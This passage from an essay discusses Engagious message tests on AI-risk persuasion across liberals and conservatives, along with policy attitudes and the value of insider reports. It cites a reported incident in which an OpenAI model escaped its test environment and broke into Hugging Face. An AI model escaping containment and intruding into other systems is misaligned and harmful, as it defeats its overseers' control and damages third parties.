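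The first script asked people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the change had a sizable persuasive effect and that the new script worked for both liberals and conservatives.

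The difference fits Onishi's finding that clear evidence of misconduct moved even supporters of the British governing party. It also fits the views of the Republican lawmakers who worried more about AI-enabled attacks than about extinction. But Engagious did not test a warning from an employee.

It is unclear from the test how much of the change came from the Hugging Face story, because Engagious also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that it dehumanises them, and acknowledged that the dangers sounded like Hollywood. It published no figures, so readers cannot judge how large the effect was or how many people it involved. The firm was looking for a message that would win support for safety rules. It described the opposing script as full of weak arguments, and real opponents will make better ones. Engagious also reports no version in which conservatives heard Trump's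 view of AI fears.

Participants in the first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. In both rounds, conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more willing to accept specific measures, such as requiring companies to report incidents and build in an off switch. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement.

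An insider who reported a hidden accident, and asked only that companies disclose such accidents, might get a hearing from people who think predictions of extinction are absurd. A president could still call the insider a partisan, as Trump did with Bright a day after Bright complained. But the president's supporters would have a specific event to consider, and they could believe it happened without accepting a forecast or a ban on new AI models.
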